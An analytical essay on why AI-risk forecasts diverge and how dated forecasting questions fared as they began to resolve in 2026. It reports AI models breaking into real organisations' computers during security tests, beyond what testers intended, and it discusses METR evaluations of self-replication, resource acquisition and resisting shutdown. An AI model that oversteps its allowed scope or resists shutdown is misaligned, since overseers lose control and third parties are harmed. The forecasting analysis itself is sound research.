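None of the studies described so far ran all these tests on one group of people, so we can't tell how much of the spread comes from each of the four sources. The best evidence is about how broad the outcome is.

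### The gap as the outcome widens

The adversarial collaboration asked the same 22 people about several outcomes, some much broader than others. Besides the main question and the companion question about the deaths of 60% of humanity, the organisers ran a survey on what AI might do over the next thousand years, which a participant had suggested. Rosenberg and colleagues grouped six of its outcomes as bad:

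- people use AI to cause human extinction on purpose
- AI causes extinction on purpose
- AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect
- AI, or people using it, cuts the population to less than half its 2023 level without causing extinction
- people use AI to do great harm, for instance by building a global surveillance state, and well-being falls below 4 out of 10
- well-being falls below 4 out of 10 because of AI, without anyone intending it

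Well-being here means the average life evaluation in the median country, measured as in the World Happiness Report. For 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

The table gives each group's median and four measures of the gap.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in points | Ratio | Gap in log-odds | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
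| AI causes 60% of humans to die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31.0 | 32 | 1.67 | 0.52 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10.0 | 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a 0.12% chance means odds of about 0.0012. The ratio of these odds is about 208, and its base-10 logarithm, 2.32, is the gap in log-odds. G, the measure behind the value of discrimination, is the gap in probability multiplied by the gap in log-odds, so in the top row it is 0.199 × 2.32, or 0.46.

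The ratio and the gap in log-odds shrink at every step. The gap in percentage points rises from 19.9 to 31 when the question changes from existential catastrophe to the deaths of 60% of humanity, then begins to fall. The institute's own measure, G, also rises with that change, so whether the wider question narrowed the disagreement depends on the measure.

The ratio is less decisive than it looks, because it depends on whether one counts catastrophe or safety. Dividing the sceptics' chance of avoiding each outcome by the concerned group's gives ratios of 1.25, 1.46, 1.42 and 1.17, which also rise before they fall. The gap in log-odds is the same size either way, and it measures how strong evidence would have to be to move the sceptics' median up to the concerned group's. For existential catastrophe, the evidence would have to be 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in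 one that is not. For any of the six bad outcomes within 1,000 years, evidence 1.6 times as likely would be enough.

The increase in points at the second step comes from the concerned group, whose median rose by 12 points, to 1.6 times its previous value. The sceptics' median rose by less than one point, but that was eight times its previous value. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked the sceptics on the forum whether they thought AI would lack the ability to kill everyone or the intention. Ash said mostly the ability, because killing 60% of people requires fewer and more likely conditions than killing everyone. Pascal expected that an AI able to kill 60% of humanity would be clever enough to wait until it could be sure of killing everyone. Kim thought that the more powerful an AI became, the less it would need to exterminate anyone. A better definition of "catastrophe" would not settle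 these disagreements about what AI will do.

The 40% and 30% in the last row are also less reliable than they look. They come from subtracting each group's median for "none of these outcomes" (60% and 70%) from 100%. The survey also asked about three separate periods, and adding the medians for those periods gives 39% for the concerned group and 39.6% for the sceptics, which would leave almost no gap.

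### Opposite worries in the same total

The near-agreement over 1,000 years hides two disagreements that point in opposite directions. One is about which bad outcomes to expect, and it is clearest in the medians for the survey's individual outcomes by 2100.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI (three routes added together) | 15.5% | 0.06% |
| Population below half its 2023 level, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
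| Well-being below 4 out of 10 (two routes added together) | 3% | 6.5% |
| Well-being between 4 and 8 | 10% | 25.5% |
| Well-being above 8 | 38% | 13.5% |
| Powerful AI exists but few people use it | 4% | 20.4% |
| Nobody develops powerful AI | 12% | 10% |

Adding medians gives only a rough estimate of the total risk. The concerned group's medians for the six bad outcomes add up to 23.5%, well below its 35% median for the chance that any of them happens. The sceptics' medians happen to add up to 7.6%, the same as their median for any of the outcomes, and most of that total comes from futures in which people survive but are miserable. The sceptics thought those futures were more likely than the concerned group did.

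The concerned participants also gave an excellent future almost three times the probability that the sceptics did. They expected AI to change the world enormously, for better or worse, while the sceptics put more weight on a middling outcome. A question only about disaster misses their disagreement about excellent outcomes.

The groups also disagreed about when the six bad outcomes might happen. The concerned group gave them a 35% chance before 2100, 3% in the following century and 1% from then until 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%, so their probabilities were higher than the concerned group's after 2100. Both groups expected powerful AI this century, defined as AI that beats human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median forecast was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group.

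But when asked by what year AI will have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics a median of 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". To explain the delay, sceptics mentioned a long tail of jobs that would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and expected physical skills to lag behind mental ones.

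Widening the question added outcomes and later centuries that worried the sceptics more than the concerned group. The two groups' total forecasts moved closer together, but the groups still disagreed about extinction this century.

### Ten minutes or an hour

The collaboration also comes closer to testing the effect of wording, because it later expanded a few of its ten-minute "flash" questions into hour-long ones with more detail. One of these was "Escalating warning shots", which requires AI to cause two disasters by 2030. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage. The second must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage. In each case, the deaths or damage must occur within three days.

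In the flash version, the median concerned participant said that a yes would mean a 37% risk of existential catastrophe, above the group's initial median of 25%. In the longer version, the figure was 17%, so a yes now suggested less risk rather than more. Individual answers varied widely, with one concerned participant giving 90% after a yes and another giving 6%. Participants may have been imagining different disasters, as Lawsen suspected had happened with other questions.

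The sceptics moved the other way, from 0.32% to 1.3%. The gap between the two groups' forecasts if the question resolved yes shrank from 36.7 percentage points to 15.7, and the ratio between those forecasts fell from 116 to 13.

The organisers sharpened the question's wording, but that may not explain this result. On 10 May 2023 they added the clarification about drones in Ukraine and terrorists' bioweapons, which limited the question to harm that AI caused autonomously or that major advances in AI had made possible. On 16 May they added that "damage" meant economic damage of the sort found in lists of the costliest disasters, and excluded financial losses such as a fall in a company's market value. Otherwise, a one-day fall in one large company's share price might have met the $10 billion threshold.

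Excluding share prices removes some trivial ways for the question to resolve yes, so a yes should have become more alarming. That fits how the sceptics' forecasts changed but not how the concerned group's did. The clarification about terrorists might explain the concerned group's change, since a disaster that people caused on purpose could frighten governments into acting without showing that AI is hard to control. But participants also had an extra 50 minutes to think, and may have used it to consider how governments would respond. Rosenberg and colleagues treat the reversal as a reason to doubt how robust such conditional forecasts are.

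The people answering had also changed. Eight concerned participants answered the flash version, and six of them said a yes would make them more worried. Seven answered the longer version, and three of them said so. The group had 11 members, so as few as four people may have answered both. Three newcomers who all saw a yes as good news could have produced the reversal without anyone changing their mind.

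To separate the effect of time from that of wording, the organisers would have needed four groups, one for each combination of wording (loose or sharp) and time (ten minutes or an hour). With 11 people on each side, each group would have had two or three people from each side.

Two other questions that participants answered twice give some idea of how much can change for other reasons.

| Question | Time allowed | Chance of a yes, concerned | Chance of a yes, sceptics | Catastrophe after a yes, concerned |
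|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 9% | 0.2% | 37% |
| | 1 hour | 5% | 0.25% | 17% |
| ARC Evals | 10 minutes | 40% | 1% | 20% |
| | 1 hour | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| US policy ideas | 10 minutes | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| | 1 hour | 36% | 50% | 18% |

The wording of "ARC Evals" hardly changed between the two versions, but the concerned group's median probability of a yes fell from 40% to 25%. More time, more discussion or a change in who answered can therefore move a median by 15 points without a sharper definition.

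The policy question was about 12 ideas for regulating AI that Luke Muehlhauser published at Open Philanthropy. The flash version required at least four of them to be implemented by 2030. The longer version required the federal government to have formally implemented at least five. Stricter criteria should make the event less likely, and the concerned group's median did fall, but the sceptics' median rose from 15% to 50%.

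The longer version also promised that a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each side would settle ambiguous cases. This may have made the sceptics more comfortable, but it can't explain why a stricter question became three times as likely to resolve yes. Ten minutes was probably not enough to work out what 12 policy proposals would involve. The gap between the groups shrank from 50 points to 14 and changed direction, and little of that change can be due to the definition.

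### Years, percentages and odds

Random assignment avoids most of these difficulties. AI Impacts, a research group that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, randomly assigned respondents different versions of its questions in its 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading venues.

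Survey respondents estimated when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half saw fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and gave a probability for each. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and gave a number of years for each. Both groups forecast the same event, but its probability reached 50% after 34 years in the first group and 17 years in the second.

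That 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast, from 2060 to 2047, during the year in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The earlier AI Impacts surveys had found the same effect of question format. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

The fixed dates may work as hints. A respondent who sees "50 years" on the form may conclude that the organisers consider it a reasonable answer, while someone who has to think of a number may never consider one that large.

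The survey also compared two descriptions of human-level AI, and it produced the two dates that Sarma and colleagues cited, 2047 for every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The gap is hard to explain, because occupations seem to consist of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

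The 69-year gap cannot be attributed entirely to the words "tasks" and "occupations", however. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents also had to forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about surgeons may have made full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues also suspect that the word "occupations" made some people think of physical work, which "tasks" did not, or that some forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility.

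Wording had a smaller effect on forecasts of extinction. The survey included several questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction, and between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. The highest share is only about 1.4 times the lowest. But these shares don't reflect changes among people whose forecasts were already far below 10%, and those forecasts differ most in ratio.

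The largest effect by far appeared in a survey of the public that the XPT's organisers ran alongside the tournament. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. Among others, who answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events, the median was less than one in ten million. The two medians for the same event differed by a factor of about a million, whereas the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts differed by a factor of eight over extinction from AI.

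The people who answered in odds also saw the examples, so this experiment changed two things at once. Superforecasters would probably move much less, because they are more used to tiny probabilities than most people. A format that everyone uses can separate two groups only if they have different habits with small numbers, for example if one rounds "very unlikely" to 1% and the other works out how many zeros to write. But the effect is a serious problem for comparisons between studies that used different formats.

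### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

Forecasts may also differ because some experts have never encountered the case for concern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or professional experience in machine learning. Field defined AGI as systems that are better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

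Even with that definition, respondents fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics averaged 2.93 when asked whether we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

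Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining its basic concepts. The survey can't show that this would change minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about a tenth of the people invited took part, and most of the safety researchers among them came through a single fellowship programme.

The adversarial collaboration was a harder test of the same idea. Its sceptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why AI could make this century decisive, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. When the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, the two groups produced very similar lists. The sceptics correctly named instrumental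 convergence, the difficulty of alignment and the pressure on companies to be careless, but their median forecast had hardly moved.

Ignorance of the arguments therefore can't explain the gap between those two groups. It could still explain some of the spread among the researchers in Field's survey, who had not spent 80 hours on the subject. Rosenberg and colleagues also allow that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarise it. One mismatch in the lists was that the sceptics were much more likely to name simple caution about unlikely disasters as one of the best reasons for concern. Some of them already held that view, and one thought a 1% risk of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% risk.

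### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues think much of the remaining spread comes from disagreements that go beyond AI. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would continue to do well beside something more intelligent than they are.

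Teshi, a concerned participant, called these two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Someone who reasons from default success lists what has to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies the probabilities. Five steps with a 25% chance each give a risk of about 0.1%. Someone who reasons from default failure lists what has to go right for humanity to survive. Five steps with a 95% chance each give a 77% chance of survival, so the risk is about 23%. The step probabilities are made up, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' actual medians, and both calculations use the same definition of extinction.

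A call between Wesley, from the concerned group, and the sceptic Blake shows how hard this disagreement is to turn into a question. Wesley compared AI to a car whose accelerator is stuck. The driver is still steering and hasn't crashed, but the car keeps getting faster, and the real disagreement is about whether the situation is stable. Blake wouldn't have been surprised by a crash, but objected that the question required it to happen before 2100, which is only a short stretch of the road.

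Wesley then questioned Blake's forecast of about one in a thousand. Blake thought existing safeguards looked insufficient and didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, which seemed to Wesley incompatible with such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to the countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake agreed that this might be fair. Wesley asked why nearly all of those possibilities should turn out well for humans. Before they finished, Wesley said that "most of the disagreements here are not resolvable by forecasts".

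Nobody tested this explanation. The organisers inferred the worldviews from what participants wrote and said while arguing about AI, so "worldview" could be a name for whatever the other explanations don't cover. They would like to find out whether the two groups would also differ over how far to trust long theoretical arguments in debates unrelated to AI. If so, the gap would have less to do with AI than either side supposes. Otherwise, it would look more like a disagreement about AI itself, which events could eventually settle.

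## What happened when the dated questions began to come due?

Some forecasts about AI can now be compared with what happened, though Wesley doubted that forecasts could settle most of his disagreements with Blake. By December 2026 the earliest XPT questions had resolved, and events had come close to resolving several of the adversarial collaboration's questions for 2030.

### A gold medal ten years early

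The XPT's organisers asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. The median superforecaster answered 2035 and the median expert 2030. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on that year's problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

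The institute treated the July results as the event the question described, but a strict resolver could have hesitated. Wilkins (2025), in *AIs score top marks in mathematics*, reports that some mathematicians were cautious because the companies had disclosed little about how their systems worked. The 2025 systems also wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so their marks depended on human readers, whereas earlier systems used a programming language that a computer could check.

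Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was nearly identical to the question that the result settled, but it also required the AI to be open source. Neither company's system was, so the question was still open in September 2025, with a median date of 28 August 2026.

The IMO question gave the XPT's organisers the indicator of AI progress they wanted, and progress was clearly faster than either group had expected. The question did not measure danger, and it had limits even as a measure of mathematical ability. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* distinguished results that would generate hype from results that would reveal something new, and noted that existing systems had already set a high baseline.

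### Who was right about the speed of AI

The medal question was one of 38 that had resolved when the institute scored the XPT's short-run forecasts. The institute counts 172 questions in all, presumably treating each date as a separate question. Four of the 38 measured what AI systems could do, and both groups underestimated progress on all four. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

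| Test | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The four results all reflect the same improvement in language models, so they are not independent and we cannot multiply the ratios in the last column. Doing so would imply that the results were about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. The evidence in the experts' favour is probably closer to that from a single question, a factor of between two and four.

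In the XPT's first round, the experts did better than the superforecasters on the questions above but worse on two questions about green technology. On these two, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

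Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and the simple rules do well on these. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the "no change" rule but not the trend rule.

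### Accuracy and worry

The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose forecasts about 2100 to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their median estimates of each long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run results therefore give no reason to prefer either the AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction by AI or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

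One possible reason is that the score combined questions on different subjects. A forecaster who expects little to change would have done well on nuclear weapons and carbon capture but badly on language models, so her overall score is a poor measure of her judgement of AI. A score based on the AI questions alone would favour the experts, who were also more worried. But the table has only four AI results, all about how fast AI improves.

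Also, the deepest disagreement is about what powerful AI would do, rather than how soon it will arrive. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups expected powerful AI this century, but the sceptics doubted that such systems would want to kill everyone, or would be able to. A forecaster who was wrong by ten years about a mathematics contest could still be right about whether AI would kill everyone.

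The next set of XPT questions closes in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute will then compare forecasters' accuracy over five to eight years with their beliefs about existential risk. The answer to one of these questions depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would be easy to verify, but it would only show how Bostrom uses a disputed term.

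### Four wordings for one kind of proof

One question in the adversarial collaboration was whether, by 2030, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or one of the 23 problems David Hilbert listed in 1900. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous unsolved math problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs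 on the proof and confirmed it the next day.

The proof came four years before the deadline. Whether AI solved it depends on how one divides the credit. In Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started in a simpler setting and steered the work to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

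Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's team relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the announcement a milestone and stressed that the paper acknowledged the joint work of mathematicians and AI models.

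Other forecasters had answered differently worded versions of the question. Among them were the members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since June 2025. The other two versions come from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) and Metaculus' *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*

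| Wording | Forecast | After the 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium Prize or Hilbert problem by 2030 (adversarial collaboration) | Answer worth nothing to the median sceptic | Yes, unless human guidance disqualifies it |
| AI solves or "substantially" assists in solving a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP) | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | Yes, unless the resolver waits for the Clay Institute |
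| An AI "operating independently" solves one, and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof (Metaculus) | Median of December 2033 | No |
| AI solves the next Millennium Prize Problem (Metaculus) | 40% | Depends on who gets the credit for Navier–Stokes |

The LEAP members also disagreed about what their question meant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the top quarter of experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and the bottom quarter gave 10% or less. Those with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while those with low forecasts applied a stricter test. One low forecaster noted that the criteria required a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Some of that spread would have disappeared if everyone had read "substantially" the same way.

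Many people with low forecasts also relied on a rule of the prize. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a solution must appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand at least two years of scrutiny before the Clay Institute considers an award. These forecasters concluded that a yes by 2027 or 2030 was almost impossible, however good AI became. They were probably right about 2027 if the resolver requires the prize itself. For 2030, the argument works only if no proof is published for years. If a journal publishes one of the 2026 proofs in 2027, the institute could consider a prize in 2029.

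In 2023, the median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration said that the answer to the question about Millennium and Hilbert problems would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same for many questions about AI's abilities, which were rarely strong cruxes. By that standard, AI proving even the most famous theorem in mathematics is not evidence about danger, although Williams's article raises the possibility that it is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI.

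The zero is hard to reconcile with some of the sceptics' own reasons. James told Stella that his view would be substantially different if they were discussing the 22nd century or later. He thought it would take a long time to build superintelligent AI, some time for it to become misaligned, and a long time for it to try to kill everyone. If the first step takes decades less than he assumed, there is more time for the other two before 2100. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that the first step may be shorter than sceptics thought in 2023, though such a proof is not superintelligence.

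### Break-ins without a shutdown

The question "Power-seeking shutdown" resolves yes if, by 2030, developers try to disable or destroy one of their own expensive AI systems after it has autonomously done one of seven things, including hacking. During 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had given the models hacking tasks but had not meant them to attack real organisations.

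| What the rules require | Did the 2026 incidents meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system cost at least $10 million to develop | Almost certainly |
| It hacked or carried out a cyberattack | Yes |
| It acted "autonomously" | Arguable, since nobody chose the real targets but people had set the task |
| Alternatively, it took steps to spread itself or to get around restraints | Arguable, depending on what was in place to stop it |
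| Alternatively, it took computing power, money, weapons or control of infrastructure, or manipulated people | Not shown by the break-ins alone |
| Its developers then tried to disable or destroy it | No known case |

The question requires only one of the seven behaviours, so a resolver who accepts that the models acted autonomously would need only the last row. The question remains open because of what the developers did afterwards.

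The organisers listed this question among the cruxes about how common dangerous goals are in AI, but the incidents are only partial evidence on that. When a model attacks the wrong computer while doing its assigned job, this shows that it can break in and that it doesn't reliably notice or respect a boundary, but not that it has goals of its own. Sceptics had argued that nobody had yet demonstrated instrumental convergence or extreme power-seeking, and they could consistently say the same after 2026. Dean, one of the sceptics, had expected power-seeking to appear as a defect that makes a system worse at its task, like a program that plays Mario by standing still. The 2026 models were competent, which doesn't fit his expectation well, but they were also doing what testers had trained or told them to do, only in the wrong place.

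A concerned forecaster can reasonably put more weight on the boundary between practice and real targets. If a model goes through a real company's defences because its instructions describe the target as practice, the outcome depends on every tester setting up every test correctly. Most of the collaboration's arguments were about a different worry, and the list of seven behaviours does not distinguish such a model from one that sets out to gain power.

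The question could still resolve yes for a poor reason, because developers will probably retire most of the models involved before 2030, and a literal resolver could count that as disabling them.

### Three abilities and no verdict

The "ARC Evals" question resolves yes only if METR or a similar group finds that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire the resources for it and resist shutdown. In August 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 for much the same abilities, under the name "rogue replication", and judged the model unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in this way. No evaluator is known to have announced since then that a model meets all three conditions, so the question appears to be open, with four years left.

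A no at the end of 2030 would reassure the concerned participants, but the break-ins of 2026 are a reason not to feel partly reassured already by the lack of a yes so far. Getting into other people's computers is one of the harder steps towards acquiring resources. But the question requires a model to be able to acquire resources, copy itself and resist removal, and no one has reported that a model went on to install working copies of itself and kept them running while people tried to remove them.

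METR's best-known measurement is the "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need. In April 2026 the longest horizon at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. LEAP's members then forecast the longest horizon by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the increase that forecasters had expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

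Even a clean measurement can leave people disagreeing about what it implies. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute because people still disagreed about what METR's evaluation results mean. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and how society would change, given various hypothetical evaluation results. According to METR, some people think that AI able to automate AI research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. The same difficulty arose when participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast what would happen if the "ARC Evals" question resolved yes.

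### A panel that votes on its own forecasts

LEAP, which is due to run for three years, is the institute's largest attempt so far to repeat such questions over time. The survey in August and September 2025 had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy research groups, a much broader group than the AI safety researchers in the adversarial collaboration. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

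In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute again asked the panel how much AI will affect society by 2040, a question members had answered about nine months earlier in their first survey. The question used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap between the two groups by about half. The public's average hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

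The panel itself resolves the AGI question. Its members forecast whether more than half of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under the definition that Lee quoted, and in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen and, assuming that it does, a median year of 2050. Lee and others quote 2050 as the panel's date for AGI, but an expert with exactly these views gives only a 40% chance (0.80 × 0.50) of a majority by then. The same expert put the 75% point, again assuming a majority comes, at 2065, so the outright chance would reach 50% somewhere around 2057.

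Resolving a question by panel vote lets the Forecasting Research Institute score the forecasts, but the wording confused people, including the institute's own staff. In the panel's first survey, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030 and forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match. The institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The forum user titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute revised its report and its post *Introducing LEAP*, according to a note on the post.

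The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster is certain that progress will be moderate but expects the panel to divide, with 20% calling it slow, 60% moderate and 20% rapid. She should answer 20% for rapid, although she thinks rapid progress is impossible. A colleague who believes rapid progress has a 20% chance, and that everyone would recognise it, should also answer 20%, so a reader of the results can't tell which view a forecaster holds.

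*A major flaw* (2025) makes a different objection, that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI by the end of 2030. The institute says that in this scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. If the critic is right, people who expect less progress have no scenario that fits their view. They would have to choose the nearest one, and they would need to imagine a world they think unlikely to make any forecast that assumes one of the scenarios.

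The panel's questions about risk rely on these scenarios. In May and June 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe. To count, it must leave more than a tenth of those living when some five-year period begins dead when that period ends. The experts' medians were:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
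|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The 10% for a rapid world is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT without any assumption about speed, and the slow world's 2% is close to the superforecasters' 2.13%. This is what one would see if the XPT's two groups were imagining different speeds, but it doesn't prove that they were, because the two sets of forecasts came from different people.

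Members also forecast the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, and the experts' median for a rapid world was 15% by 2100. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in a rapid world and about 30% in a slow one. The written reasons resemble Blake's remark about asteroids. Forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others disagreed and treated the remaining routes as large risks of their own. The share therefore depends on both how dangerous people think AI is and how they use the word "cause".

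Read literally, the threshold for catastrophes from any cause also counts ordinary deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years even without a disaster. A disaster would therefore have to kill only about 6% more, or roughly 500 million people, to meet the threshold. Metaculus' Ragnarök question, which measures the fall in population, could require a disaster more than twice as deadly.

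The groups agreed much more closely on a smaller event. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Assuming that such an event occurs, both groups gave a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031.

The death threshold is much lower than the damage threshold. US regulators typically value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so 50 deaths are equivalent to well under $1 billion, less than a hundredth of the damage threshold. The death threshold will therefore almost certainly decide the question. One crash of an automated train could be enough, and forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. A yes would show that AI had become part of dangerous machinery, but it would be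 little evidence for Carlsmith's fourth premise, which requires ten times the damage and a misaligned system that seeks power.

The same survey produced the clearest near miss of 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A government had stepped in to restrict leading models, but the order did not count because the models were already out. Some forecasters who gave later dates had predicted that restrictions would come after release, arguing that governments usually regulate how people use a product once it is available.

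### How often questions fail outright

These questions all had answers, even if arguable ones, but platforms also annul questions, closing them without a yes or a no, usually because the wording or the data source has failed. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. To find out whether AI could do better, they built a system in which language models with web access draft questions, tighten the criteria and reject weak ones. It kept 1,499 of about 14,000 drafts, all due to resolve between October and December 2025.

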